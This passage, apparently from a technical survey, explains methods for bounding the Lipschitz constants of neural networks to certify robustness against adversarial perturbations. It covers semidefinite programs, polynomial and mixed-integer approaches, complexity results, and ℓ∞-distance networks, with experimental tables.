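GroupSort and Householder activations mix coordinates, so no slope interval describes them. One can write MaxMin using ReLU, as a linear map of (x₁, x₂) plus terms in relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁), but LipSDP then gives MaxMin a constant of √2 instead of 1. Its constraints allow both ReLUs to be active at once, which cannot happen. The Jacobian would then be [[1, 0], [1, 0]], which has norm √2.

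*Novel Quadratic Constraints* uses two properties of sorting instead. If a group's inputs change by the vector a and its outputs by c, then ‖c‖₂ ≤ ‖a‖₂, and the entries of a and c have the same sum. So for every λ ≥ 0 and every real γ,

λ(‖a‖₂² − ‖c‖₂²) + γ((Σaᵢ)² − (Σcᵢ)²) ≥ 0.

Each group contributes a block λI + γJ to T, where J is the all-ones matrix. For one hidden layer, the matrix inequality splits into two conditions:

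UᵀTU ⪯ ρI and VᵀV ⪯ T.

They amount to a product bound in which √(hᵀTh) replaces the Euclidean length of h in the hidden layer. GroupSort never increases this length, so the program can choose the T that gives the smallest bound. For example, suppose U doubles the sum of two coordinates and halves their difference, and V halves the sum and doubles the difference. Both have norm 2, so the product bound is 4. MaxMin keeps the sum and replaces the difference by its absolute value, so the network's true constant is 1. The program finds this constant by giving the squared sum one sixteenth the weight of the squared difference.

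A Householder activation changes only the component along its vector v, so the same argument works with I − vvᵀ in place of J.

The experiments used MaxMin networks trained on MNIST to more than 96% accuracy. In the table, the number of layers is the number of weight matrices. The second column gives the largest gradient norm found at 200,000 random inputs, which is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. A dash means the method returned no bound.

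| Layers × units | Sampled | New constraints (time) | MaxMin rewritten with ReLU | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 21.0 | 22.6 (54 s) | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 2 × 128 | 55.4 | 70.9 (182 s) | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| 5 × 64 | 232 | 387 (360 s) | 623 | 521 |
| 8 × 256 | 207 | 642 (612 s) | – | 934 |
| 18 × 128 | 536 | 24,271 (300 s) | – | 74,167 |

For the smallest network, a search over all sorting patterns gave an upper bound of 22.0, so the semidefinite bound is within 8% of the true constant. At 18 layers, the semidefinite bound is a third of the product bound but 45 times the sampled value. Sampling may miss steep points, so the gap between the bound and the true constant could be smaller. With this bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 0.0003.

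### Ellipsoids and cubes

LipSDP depends on the ℓ2 norm because its argument adds up quadratic expressions. The squared Euclidean length of δ is quadratic, and so is δᵀPδ for any positive definite matrix P, so LipSDP extends with no loss to norms whose unit ball is an ellipsoid. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, which no single quadratic inequality describes. For the ℓ∞ norm, Fazlyab and colleagues suggest converting the ℓ2 bound, which multiplies it by √d for d inputs.

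*Novel Quadratic Constraints* does better for networks with a single output, following work by Wang and colleagues on slope-restricted activations. It describes the cube by d inequalities, δⱼ² ≤ 1, and gives each a multiplier μⱼ ≥ 0. With one hidden layer, and in the simplified form used for the experiments, the condition is

```
[ Σμⱼ − 2ρ     0                V  ]
[ 0            UᵀTU − diag(μ)   0  ]
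[ Vᵀ           0               −T  ]   ⪯ 0.
```

Applying it to the vector (1, δ, h) gives 2Vh ≤ 2ρ − Σμⱼ(1 − δⱼ²), which is at most 2ρ everywhere in the cube. The bound on the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is therefore ρ rather than its square root.

The program encloses the cube in the ellipsoid Σμⱼδⱼ² ≤ Σμⱼ and finds the μ that gives the tightest bound. Equal multipliers μⱼ give the ordinary conversion from ℓ2. Unequal multipliers help when some pixels affect the output less than others. The table gives the ℓ∞ results for the score of the digit 8.

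| Layers × units | Sampled | New constraints | Converted from ℓ2 | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 142 | 203 | 633 | 543 |
| 2 × 128 | 668 | 1,059 | 1,984 | 4,889 |
| 8 × 256 | 1,845 | 9,256 | 17,978 | 1.1 billion |
| 18 × 128 | 686 | 196,890 | 679,590 | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ |

The converted values are 28 times the ℓ2 bounds in the previous table. Those bounds cover all ten scores, so the comparison probably favors the direct method somewhat. For two of the networks with one hidden layer, rewriting MaxMin with ReLU gave a slightly smaller ℓ∞ bound than the new constraints did (1,033 versus 1,059 for 128 units).

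The restriction to one output also increases computation time. Certifying a prediction tightly requires a bound on the difference between each pair of scores, and ten classes have 45 pairs. The 8 × 256 network took 769 seconds for one score, so 45 bounds at that rate would take almost ten hours. The next section covers other ℓ∞ bounds, including semidefinite ones whose looseness is limited by Grothendieck's inequality.

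### Splitting the program by layer

LipSDP's matrix grows with the total number of units. With one multiplier per unit, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. For a network with 500 layers of 100 units, they split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. This took 708 seconds but reintroduced some of the looseness of the product bound.

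Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, split the program without that loss. They assign a positive definite matrix Xₖ to the output of each layer k and measure a difference d there by √(dᵀXₖd). A layer relu(Wx + b) does not increase these lengths if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries satisfies

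```
[ Xₖ₋₁    −WᵀΛ    ]
[ −ΛW     2Λ − Xₖ ]   ⪰ 0.
```

Setting the input matrix to ρI and the output matrix to I gives the bound √ρ for the whole network. If every Xₖ is a multiple of the identity, the best result is the product bound. Pauli and colleagues prove that optimising all the Xₖ together gives exactly LipSDP's bound for fully connected networks. Convolutional, pooling, residual and GroupSort layers each have their own version of the condition, so the method also covers networks that mix them.

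For an 18-layer residual network with fully connected layers of width 64, trained on MNIST, joint optimisation gave a bound of 13.6 in 229 seconds, close to the empirical lower bound of 13.3. Cutting the network at every residual block reduced the time to 4 seconds but raised the bound to 24.4, nearly as large as the product bound of 26.0. For a convolutional residual network of the same depth, the joint bound was 101, compared with 343 for the product bound and 15 for the empirical lower bound. Part of the gap between the joint bound and the lower bound comes from simplifications that keep the program small, such as using the same matrix at every image position.

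### Choosing the multipliers one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, make the computation faster by giving up joint optimisation. For weight matrices A₁, …, A_l and slopes in [0, 1], they start from P₀ = I and compute

Pₖ = Λₖ − ¼ Λₖ Aₖ Pₖ₋₁⁻¹ Aₖᵀ Λₖ

for each hidden layer in turn. Any diagonal matrices Λₖ that keep every Pₖ positive definite give a sound bound, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of A_l P_(l−1)⁻¹ A_lᵀ. ECLipsE chooses each Λₖ by solving a small semidefinite program that involves the next weight matrix. ECLipsE-Fast ignores the next matrix and uses a formula, Λₖ = λₖI with

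λₖ = 2 / ‖Aₖ Pₖ₋₁⁻¹ Aₖᵀ‖₂.

For relu(x) − relu(x − 1), the formula gives λ₁ = 1 and a bound of √2, which lies between the product bound of 2 and the true Lipschitz constant of 1. ECLipsE gives bounds arbitrarily close to 1, but not 1 itself, because its inequalities are strict.

For n hidden layers of m units, Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity as O(n⁴m⁴) for LipSDP, O(nm⁴) for ECLipsE and O(nm³) for ECLipsE-Fast. In their tests on random networks with 80 units per layer and a 15-minute limit, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50. With 50 layers and a 30-minute limit, ECLipsE failed at 300 units per layer, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at 1,000. On three-layer networks trained on MNIST, with 100 to 400 units, all the methods gave similar bounds, so the fastest was the best choice.

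ECLipsE requires α = 0. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) remove this restriction in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* and give every unit its own slope interval. They narrow these intervals by considering only inputs within a distance r of a point x₀. At each layer, the recursion bounds the Lipschitz constant Lᵢ of the map from the network's input to the input of unit i. That unit's input then stays within rLᵢ of its value at x₀, so α and β need to cover only the slopes of σ on that range.

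Local intervals make the bound depend on the biases again. For relu(x) − relu(x − 1) with x between 2 and 4, both units are always active, so both intervals shrink to [1, 1] and the bound falls to the true local value, 0. But the intervals must contain every slope that can occur. Xu and Sivaranjani's printed formula for the largest slope of tanh between a and b, 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)), is wrong when a < 0 < b. Between −1 and 1 it gives 0.42, although the slope at zero is 1, so a certifier that used it could report a false bound.

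The proof that every step has a solution assumes αβ ≥ 0. GELU violates this globally but satisfies it for any unit whose input stays above about −0.75. The closed-form variant needs this assumption, but the variants that solve semidefinite programs don't, because small enough multipliers always satisfy their constraints.

The tests include random ReLU networks with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units. As the input region shrinks, the bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre, which is the best possible value. The drawback for certification is that each test input needs its own computation, and a bound for the ball of radius r cannot certify a radius larger than r.

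### When the extra cost is worth paying

A global semidefinite bound takes minutes or hours to compute, but only once per network, and certifying each input afterwards takes no more computation than with the product bound. If training has already made the product bound tight, the certified radii can grow very little. For the GloRo network in the first section, even the exact constant would increase them by at most 44%. With orthogonal weights and MaxMin, a product bound of 1 is already exact.

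For deep networks trained without control of their Lipschitz constant, the improvement is larger but may not matter, as the 18-layer MaxMin network shows. The semidefinite bound is most useful between these extremes, when the weights are moderate but the product bound is still loose. Pauli and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and for the fully connected residual network the semidefinite bound nearly doubles every certified radius.

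Large convolutional networks are still difficult for semidefinite methods. For a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, the joint program ran out of memory on a laptop with 32 GB. Splitting the network gave a bound of 1,273 after about seven and a half hours. LipLT, which doesn't solve a semidefinite program, gave a tighter bound of 787.

Semidefinite constraints can also guide training, at least for small networks. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) adds ρ to the training loss of regression networks with one hidden ReLU layer. It fixes the multipliers, the output weights and the pattern of active units on the training data, which makes the remaining problem convex. When the method starts from a trained network, the solution is never worse than that network on the combined objective of prediction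 error and Lipschitz bound.

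## Tighter bounds for perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm

The product bound tends to be looser in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, computed both for an MNIST network with 256 hidden ReLU units. In ℓ2, the product bound was 2.4 times the steepest slope they found by sampling, and in ℓ∞ it was 8.8 times. They suggest the looser bound may be why GloRo training worked in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

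For networks with one hidden layer, a semidefinite program removes most of the overestimate in the Lipschitz bound, with a guaranteed limit on what remains. Deeper networks have no comparable guarantee, and the exact methods are slow.

### The ℓ1 norm of the gradient

For a function with a single output, such as the difference between two class scores, the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) give a short proof for piecewise linear functions in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. The proof covers every ℓp norm, provided the gradient is measured in the dual norm. Inside a linear piece with gradient a, moving every coordinate i by the same small amount in the direction of the sign of aᵢ changes the output by ‖a‖₁ per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so the constant is at least ‖a‖₁. The constant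 is also no greater than the largest ‖a‖₁ over all pieces, because a straight line between two points crosses finitely many pieces and Hölder's inequality limits the change on each.

Take

f(x) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂).

The first weight matrix, W₁, has a largest absolute row sum of 2, and the second, the row (1, 1), also has an absolute sum of 2, so the product bound is 4. But the gradient is always (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) or (2, 0), so the exact constant is 2. To reach 4, a perturbation would have to raise both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as fast as possible, but any change in x₂ that raises one lowers the other.

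The chain rule can give a wrong gradient at the kinks of ReLU. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give the example 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x). This function equals x, but PyTorch computes its slope at x = 0 as 2 because it sets ReLU's slope there to zero. They prove that the chain rule gives correct results unless the kinks of several units line up in an exceptional way, which happens only for a set of weights of measure zero.

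### One hidden layer as a matrix norm

Let f(x) = u σ(Wx + b), where u is a row of output weights, and let s be the vector of activation slopes at x. The gradient of f is As, where A = Wᵀ diag(u). For ReLU, every slope lies between 0 and 1, so the largest value of ‖As‖₁ over all such s is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This bound, which Wang and colleagues call the formal Lipschitz constant, does not depend on the biases, so the maximum also includes combinations of slopes that no input produces.

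Since ‖As‖₁ is convex in s, its maximum is at a corner of the cube, where every slope is 0 or 1. Writing s = (e + t)/2, where e is the all-ones vector and t is a vector of signs, gives

max ‖As‖₁ = ½ max ‖At + Ae‖₁ = ½ ‖[A, Ae]‖∞→1.

The matrix [A, Ae] is A with its row sums added as an extra column. In the ∞→1 norm, this column can take either sign, but this doesn't change the maximum because flipping all the signs leaves the ℓ1 norm unchanged. For the example, the matrix is [[1, 1, 2], [1, −1, 0]]. Its ∞→1 norm is 4, which gives the exact constant, 2.

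The same substitution works for slopes in any interval [α, β]. The formal constant is then the ∞→1 norm of the matrix formed by appending the column ½(α + β)Ae to ½(β − α)A. This covers tanh, the sigmoid, GELU and SiLU. For the absolute value, the appended column is zero.

The formal constant avoids a limitation of the product bound. A network with coordinatewise activations that computes the maximum of d inputs must have layer ∞-norms whose product is at least d, as the section on approximation showed, but its formal constant can still be 1. For inputs between 0 and 1, the maximum of a and b is |a + b|/2 + |a − b|/2. If the two absolute values have slopes s₁ and s₂ between −1 and 1, the gradient is ((s₁ + s₂)/2, (s₁ − s₂)/2), and its ℓ1 norm is the larger of |s₁| and |s₂|, which is at most 1. Taking pairwise maxima in further rounds keeps the norm at most 1. Coordinatewise networks can therefore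 represent these functions with a small formal constant, but using it for certification requires computing or bounding it.

### Grothendieck's inequality

Computing the formal constant exactly is NP-hard, like computing the ∞→1 norm of a general matrix. The semidefinite relaxation replaces every sign with a unit vector. In the example, the columns of [A, Ae] receive unit vectors t₁, t₂ and τ, and the absolute value of each row's sum becomes a Euclidean length. The bound is

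½ max (‖t₁ + t₂ + 2τ‖₂ + ‖t₁ − t₂‖₂).

The squared lengths of t₁ + t₂ and t₁ − t₂ always add up to 4, so the maximum in brackets is 2 + 2√2. The bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, while the exact value is 2 and the product bound is 4.

Grothendieck's inequality limits the error for matrices of any size. For every real matrix M and all unit vectors uᵢ and vⱼ,

Σ mᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ ≤ K_G ‖M‖∞→1, with K_G < 1.783.

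Krivine's proof turns the vectors back into signs by drawing a random Gaussian vector g and replacing each unit vector with the sign of its inner product with g. For unit vectors a and b, the expected product of the two signs is (2/π) arcsin⟨a, b⟩. The sum to be bounded is linear in the inner products, so Krivine removes the arcsine by replacing uᵢ and vⱼ, before taking signs, with other unit vectors whose inner products are sin(c⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩), where c = ln(1 + √2). The power series of the sine shows how to build these from tensor powers of the original vectors, and this value of c gives them length 1. The arcsine then cancels the sine, and the expected product of signs is (2c/π)⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩. The random signs therefore achieve on average 2c/π, or 56.1%, of the relaxation's value. The best signs do at least as well, so the relaxation is too large by a factor of at most 1/0.561, or about 1.782.

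For one hidden layer, the semidefinite bound is thus less than 1.783 times the formal constant. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had used an equivalent program in 2018, but as a heuristic. Wang and colleagues also derive the ℓ2 version, whose factor is √(π/2), or about 1.25. They show that LipSDP is the dual of this ℓ2 version for one hidden layer, so LipSDP overestimates the formal ℓ2 constant by at most about 25%.

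### Results on trained networks

Wang and colleagues trained ReLU networks on MNIST to more than 92% accuracy and bounded the ℓ∞ constant of the score for the digit 8. The table compares their bound with the product bound and LiPopt, a method based on polynomials. A dash means LiPopt could not handle the network.

| Hidden layers × units | Sampled | Semidefinite bound (time) | LiPopt | Product bound |
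|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 135 | 142 (22 s) | 180 | 412 |
| 1 × 16 | 175 | 185 (22 s) | 259 | 579 |
| 1 × 64 | 254 | 288 (32 s) | 510 | 1,208 |
| 1 × 256 | 307 | 425 (71 s) | 1,012 | 2,697 |
| 2 × 64 | 312 | 529 (121 s) | – | 9,024 |
| 6 × 64 | 1,169 | 5,157 (284 s) | – | 14 million |
| 7 × 64 | 1,131 | 8,327 (330 s) | – | 82 million |

For the two smallest networks, a search through all activation patterns gave a formal constant equal to the sampled slope. The true constant lies between these two values, so it equals both. Ignoring the biases therefore introduced no error for these networks, and the semidefinite bound was 6% too high. With 256 units, the semidefinite bound was at most 38% too high.

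For deeper networks, the program combines LipSDP's constraints on the hidden units with the description of the cube from the previous section. The bound is still sound, and with seven hidden layers it is almost 10,000 times smaller than the product bound. But it is 7.4 times the sampled slope. This gap may arise because sampling missed steep points, the formal constant exceeds the true one, or the relaxation is loose. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

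The factor of 1.783 does not carry over to deeper networks. With two hidden layers, the formal gradient contains products of slopes from different layers, so the matrix norm becomes a norm of a three-dimensional array. Nobody knows a constant-factor algorithm for such norms in general. The arrays from networks have extra structure, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether their program has any guarantee for all deeper networks.

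### Polynomial certificates

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, introduced LiPopt, which treats the formal constant as the maximum of a polynomial. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a vector t whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. For the example, the polynomial is therefore

P = t₁(s₁ + s₂) + t₂(s₁ − s₂).

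The following identity proves that P never exceeds 2:

2 − P = s₁(1 − t₁) + s₂(1 − t₁) + (1 − s₁)(1 + t₂) + (1 − s₂)(1 − t₂).

Every factor on the right is non-negative, and multiplying out verifies the identity. LiPopt finds such identities by fixing a maximum degree and computing the smallest λ for which λ − P is a non-negative combination of products of this kind. Matching coefficients turns this into a linear program. By another theorem of Krivine's, the bounds approach the formal constant as the degree grows.

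In the example, the linear program gives the exact constant, while the semidefinite program gives 2.41. If the absolute value replaces ReLU, the semidefinite program gives the tighter bound.

| Function | Exact | Semidefinite bound | Linear program, degree 2 | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | 2.41 | 2 | 4 |
| abs(x₁ + x₂) + abs(x₁ − x₂) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 4 |

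On the trained networks with one hidden layer, the semidefinite bound was always lower than LiPopt's, by 21% with 8 hidden units and 58% with 256.

LiPopt's main problem is the number of products of variables it has to handle. The degree has to be at least the number of weight matrices, because P has that degree. An MNIST network with 100 hidden units has about 1.5 million products of degree up to two and 930 million of degree up to three. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers for convolutional and pruned networks by multiplying only variables that feed into the same unit of the last hidden layer. This helps less in fully connected networks. Wang and colleagues estimated that a single degree-three bound would take at least 200 hours for a network with only 8 hidden units.

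LiPopt uses only the range of each activation's slope. Latorre and colleagues assume a differentiable activation, such as softplus or ELU, because the theorem they use to relate the Lipschitz constant to the gradient requires one. This excludes ReLU, but a more general theorem by Jordan and Dimakis removes this restriction.

For other perturbation norms, t ranges over the ℓp unit ball. When p is an even integer, a single polynomial inequality, t₁^p + … + t_d^p ≤ 1, describes the ball. When p = 3, the inequality contains |tᵢ|³, which is not a polynomial, and when p = 2.5, it contains fractional powers. Adding variables can give a polynomial description for any rational p, but it enlarges the program. For irrational p, no finite set of polynomial inequalities describes the ball.

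Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, use polynomials to describe ReLU itself. If a unit has input z, output y and slope v, then

y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ z, y ≥ 0,
v(v − 1) = 0, (v − ½)z ≥ 0.

These conditions tie each slope to the unit's input, so the biases affect the result again. For example, relu(x) − relu(−x − 0.1) has formal constant 2, because the formal constant allows both slopes to be 1 at once. The first slope can be 1 only if x ≥ 0 and the second only if x ≤ −0.1, so the maximum of the polynomial problem is the true constant, 1, although a relaxation may give a larger value. Similar conditions exist for leaky ReLU, the absolute value and linear splines, but not for tanh, softplus and GELU, which involve exponentials. For those three, only the slope range is available.

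Chen and colleagues tested their semidefinite relaxation on an MNIST network with 500 hidden units, which Raghunathan and colleagues had trained to have a small semidefinite bound. For one class score, they obtained an ℓ∞ bound of 14.6 in 3.4 hours. A simpler relaxation gave 17.9 in 48 minutes, and LiPopt ran out of memory. The steepest sampled slope was 9.7. Bounds on the score differences certified 67.6% of the test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, compared with 65% for the original method. The ordinarily trained network with 256 units had a bound of 425. Training seems to have affected the bound far more than the choice of relaxation did, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

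### Exact constants of small networks

Jordan and Dimakis compute the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants of ReLU networks exactly with a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be integers. Each ReLU gets a variable a that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The forward pass multiplies the unit's input by a, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same a. If a quantity x lies between known limits l and u, linear inequalities can express the product y = ax:

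l·a ≤ y ≤ u·a and x − u(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

When a = 0, the first pair forces y = 0, and when a = 1, the second forces y = x. Because the limits must be finite, the method, LipMIP, works only on a bounded set of inputs. It can take exponential time, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

The approach extends to other piecewise linear activations, including MaxMin, since max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a). With a smooth activation, the gradient takes infinitely many values, so a finite set of on-off variables cannot describe it exactly.

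Knowing the exact constant makes it possible to measure the error of other methods. The MNIST networks in the table distinguish ones from sevens and have three hidden layers of 20 units. Their constants apply to ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1. The networks for synthetic data have ten inputs, and their constants apply to the unit cube.

| Method | Error on MNIST (time) | Error on synthetic data (time) |
|---|---|---|
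| Largest sampled gradient | −42% (0.3 s) | −33% (0.3 s) |
| CLEVER | −37% (21 s) | +28% (1.8 s) |
| LipMIP | 0 (69 s) | 0 (39 s) |
| LipMIP without the integer constraint | +39% (0.2 s) | +362% (0.03 s) |
| Fast-Lip (interval bounds on slopes) | +63% (0.002 s) | +388% (0.001 s) |
| LipSDP | +114% (21 s) | +39% (2.7 s) |
| Product bound, converted from ℓ2 | +213% (under 1 ms) | +997% (under 1 ms) |

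Sampling underestimated the true constant by 42% on MNIST, so a bound can look much looser than it is when compared with sampled slopes. Treating CLEVER's estimate as a bound would have overstated the certified radii on MNIST by 59%. LipSDP ranked near the bottom of the provable bounds on MNIST but first on the synthetic data, probably because converting an ℓ2 constant to ℓ∞ multiplies it by 28 for MNIST's 784 inputs but only by 3.2 for the synthetic data's ten.

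### Bounds around a single input

A local bound needs to hold only in a small region, where many units may stay on or off throughout. For the example f, if inputs are within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 from (0, 2), x₁ + x₂ stays between 1 and 3, and x₁ − x₂ stays between −3 and −1, so the second ReLU is always off. Deleting its row from the first weight matrix and its entry from the second lowers the product bound from 4 to 2 · 1 = 2, which is exact in this region. Huang and colleagues built this deletion into training in 2021. The deletion is sound in every ℓp norm, because removing rows or columns never increases an induced norm.

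A certifier can delete a ReLU unit whose input stays negative because ReLU is flat there. Softplus always has a positive slope, so neither unit can be deleted. The certifier can still scale each unit's weight by the unit's largest slope, which is 0.95 for the first unit and 0.27 for the second, whose input stays between −3 and −1. The product bound becomes 2 · (0.95 + 0.27), or about 2.44, although the local constant is at most 1.91.

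Even with ReLU, deletion removes nothing where all units are on. Around (2, 0), f is linear with gradient (2, 0), so its Lipschitz constant there is 2, but the product bound is still 4. Getting 2 requires combining the layers before taking the norm.

*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) does this by propagating zonotopes through the network. A zonotope is the set of points c + Ey where every coordinate of y lies between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, but an activation does not, so the method encloses the activation's graph between two parallel lines, as close together as possible, and adds the gap between them as a new direction. The forward pass gives a range for each unit's input, and therefore for the slope of its activation. A backward pass then multiplies by these slope ranges and the transposed weight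 matrices to produce a zonotope that contains every possible gradient.

The last step is to find the largest ℓ1 norm in this zonotope. By the same argument as for one hidden layer, it equals ‖[E, c]‖∞→1. Grothendieck's inequality therefore applies to this step at any depth, though not to the errors from enclosing activations and slopes. Since the semidefinite relaxation can be slow, Jordan and Dimakis use a linear relaxation solvable in time proportional to the number of entries in E.

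The method handles ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. However, the printed formula for the largest slope of tanh or the sigmoid has the same mistake as Xu and Sivaranjani's. It omits the peak at zero when the input range includes zero.

On ReLU networks of width 100 with two inputs, the zonotope method gave the tightest provable bounds among the fast methods until the networks reached nine hidden layers. At that depth LipSDP was tighter but a thousand times slower. Supplying LipMIP with ranges from zonotopes instead of intervals made the exact computation up to 100 times faster. The zonotope method also scales to image generators. For a tanh generator trained on CIFAR-10, it bounded the Lipschitz constant from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 by 2,260 in 3.9 seconds, while Fast-Lip gave a bound of 297,000.

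CROWN, a 2018 verifier for general activations, works similarly but bounds each unit between two linear functions of the input. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) extends such linear bounds to the backward pass. For smooth activations, these methods are no longer exact but still benefit from narrow slope ranges.

### Limits on fast algorithms

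For networks with two or more hidden layers, no fast algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant within any fixed factor, in any ℓp norm, unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues prove this by starting with networks with one hidden layer, for which it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive. Applying a ReLU to that output gives a function whose Lipschitz constant is positive if the output is ever positive and zero otherwise. An algorithm that approximates the constant within any fixed factor can distinguish these two cases, so it would solve the NP-hard problem.

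Jordan and Dimakis had earlier ruled out approximation factors almost as large as the network for ℓ1 and ℓ∞. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but Froese and colleagues restate the result as NP-hardness, which does not need that assumption. Neither theorem settles whether the semidefinite program has a guarantee for deeper networks, because that question concerns the formal constant.

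With one hidden layer, computing the true constant exactly is NP-hard for every p. The biases are part of the difficulty. For ℓ1 perturbations, for example, the formal constant is the largest coordinate of As in absolute value, which can be found in one pass over A by summing the positive and negative entries of each row separately and taking the largest total in absolute value. The true ℓ1 constant is NP-hard to compute because it also depends on which units can be active together.

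When the number of inputs, d, and the number of weight matrices, ℓ, are fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time by listing the network's linear pieces, since a network with n units per layer has at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) of them. However, the exponent grows with d. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is W[1]-hard for one hidden layer and W[ℓ−1]-hard for ℓ weight matrices, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the network's size, with an exponent that does not depend on d, is unlikely to exist.

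The proof for one hidden layer encodes the search for a clique (a set of vertices that are all connected to each other) with one vertex from each of k colours. The network has one input per colour, whose value stands for a vertex. The output has narrow spikes at values that stand for vertices and at pairs of values that stand for edges. All T = k + k(k − 1)/2 types of spike can occur together only at a clique. An extra input shifts all the others together, so the slopes of the spikes add up along it. In every ℓp norm, the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if the clique exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it does not.

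Froese and colleagues also prove that listing the pieces is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The W-hardness results rule out an algorithm with a fixed exponent under a weaker assumption, that at least one problem in W[1] has no such algorithm. If the number of layers is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

The Lipschitz constant is easier to compute for input-convex ReLU networks, in which every weight after the first layer is non-negative. The output of such a network is a convex function, the maximum of finitely many affine functions. The convex hull of their gradients is a polytope that may have a huge number of corners, but it is the projection of another polytope with a short description. For ℓ1 perturbations, the constant is the largest absolute coordinate of any point in the hull, which takes 2d linear programs to find, where d is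 the number of inputs. For ℓ∞ perturbations, it is the largest ℓ1 norm of any point in the hull, which takes one linear program for each of the 2^d sign patterns. This is feasible for ten inputs, which need 1,024 programs, but not for an image.

The example f is input-convex. Its hull is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), and the four linear programs give 2. A two-class classifier can use a single convex score in this way. With more classes, certification needs differences between scores, and the difference of two convex functions is usually not convex.

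## Networks designed for the ℓ∞ norm

Bounding the ℓ∞ constant of an ordinary network is either slow or loose, and constraining its layers prevents it from representing functions as simple as the maximum. A network can avoid both problems by using layers that never increase ℓ∞ distances, whatever their parameters. ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet are the main examples. By 2022 they could certify about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, several points more than interval-based training achieved at the time. Networks for ℓ2 have since grown much larger and certify higher percentages of images, but at radii that allow far smaller perturbations in most directions.

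### The distance neuron

An ordinary neuron takes the inner product of its input with a weight vector. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replace the inner product with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

The parameters w and b can take any values, and the neuron needs no activation because it is already nonlinear. By the triangle inequality,

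|‖x − w‖∞ − ‖x′ − w‖∞| ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞.

Therefore, no unit in a layer can change by more than ‖x − x′‖∞ when the layer's input changes from x to x′. Since the ℓ∞ norm of the layer's change is the largest change of any unit, the layer is 1-Lipschitz. A stack of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius is half the margin.

The argument fails for distance neurons in other norms. If a layer contains two copies of ‖x − w‖₂, both can change by ‖δ‖₂ at once, which moves the output by √2 · ‖δ‖₂ in ℓ2. With 5,120 copies, the factor is about 72.

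A single distance neuron can compute the maximum of its inputs. Set every coordinate of w to −c and b to −c, with c large enough that no input is below −c. Every xᵢ + c is then non-negative, so

max |xᵢ + c| − c = max xᵢ.

Distance networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function f on a bounded set, and a width of d + 2 is enough for d inputs. Zhang and colleagues prove this by taking the maximum of the pyramids f(z) − ‖x − z‖∞ over a fine grid of points z. They don't add up local bumps, as the usual proof for ReLU networks does, because a sum of 1-Lipschitz functions may not be 1-Lipschitz. No pyramid rises above f, because f is 1-Lipschitz. If z is within ε/2 of x, the pyramid at z has height at least f(x) − ε at x, so the maximum there is within ε of f(x). The number of grid points grows exponentially with d.

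Certifying a finite dataset takes far fewer units. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) considers n images in which any two from different classes are more than 2r apart in ℓ∞ distance. It shows that a two-layer distance network with n hidden units can exactly compute the nearest-neighbour scores from the section on approximation, and so certify every image at radius r. The value of r is 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 (about 27/255) for CIFAR-10, above the usual test radii of 0.3 and 8/255. But the network memorises the dataset, so the theorem gives no guarantee for new images.

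### Training one coordinate at a time

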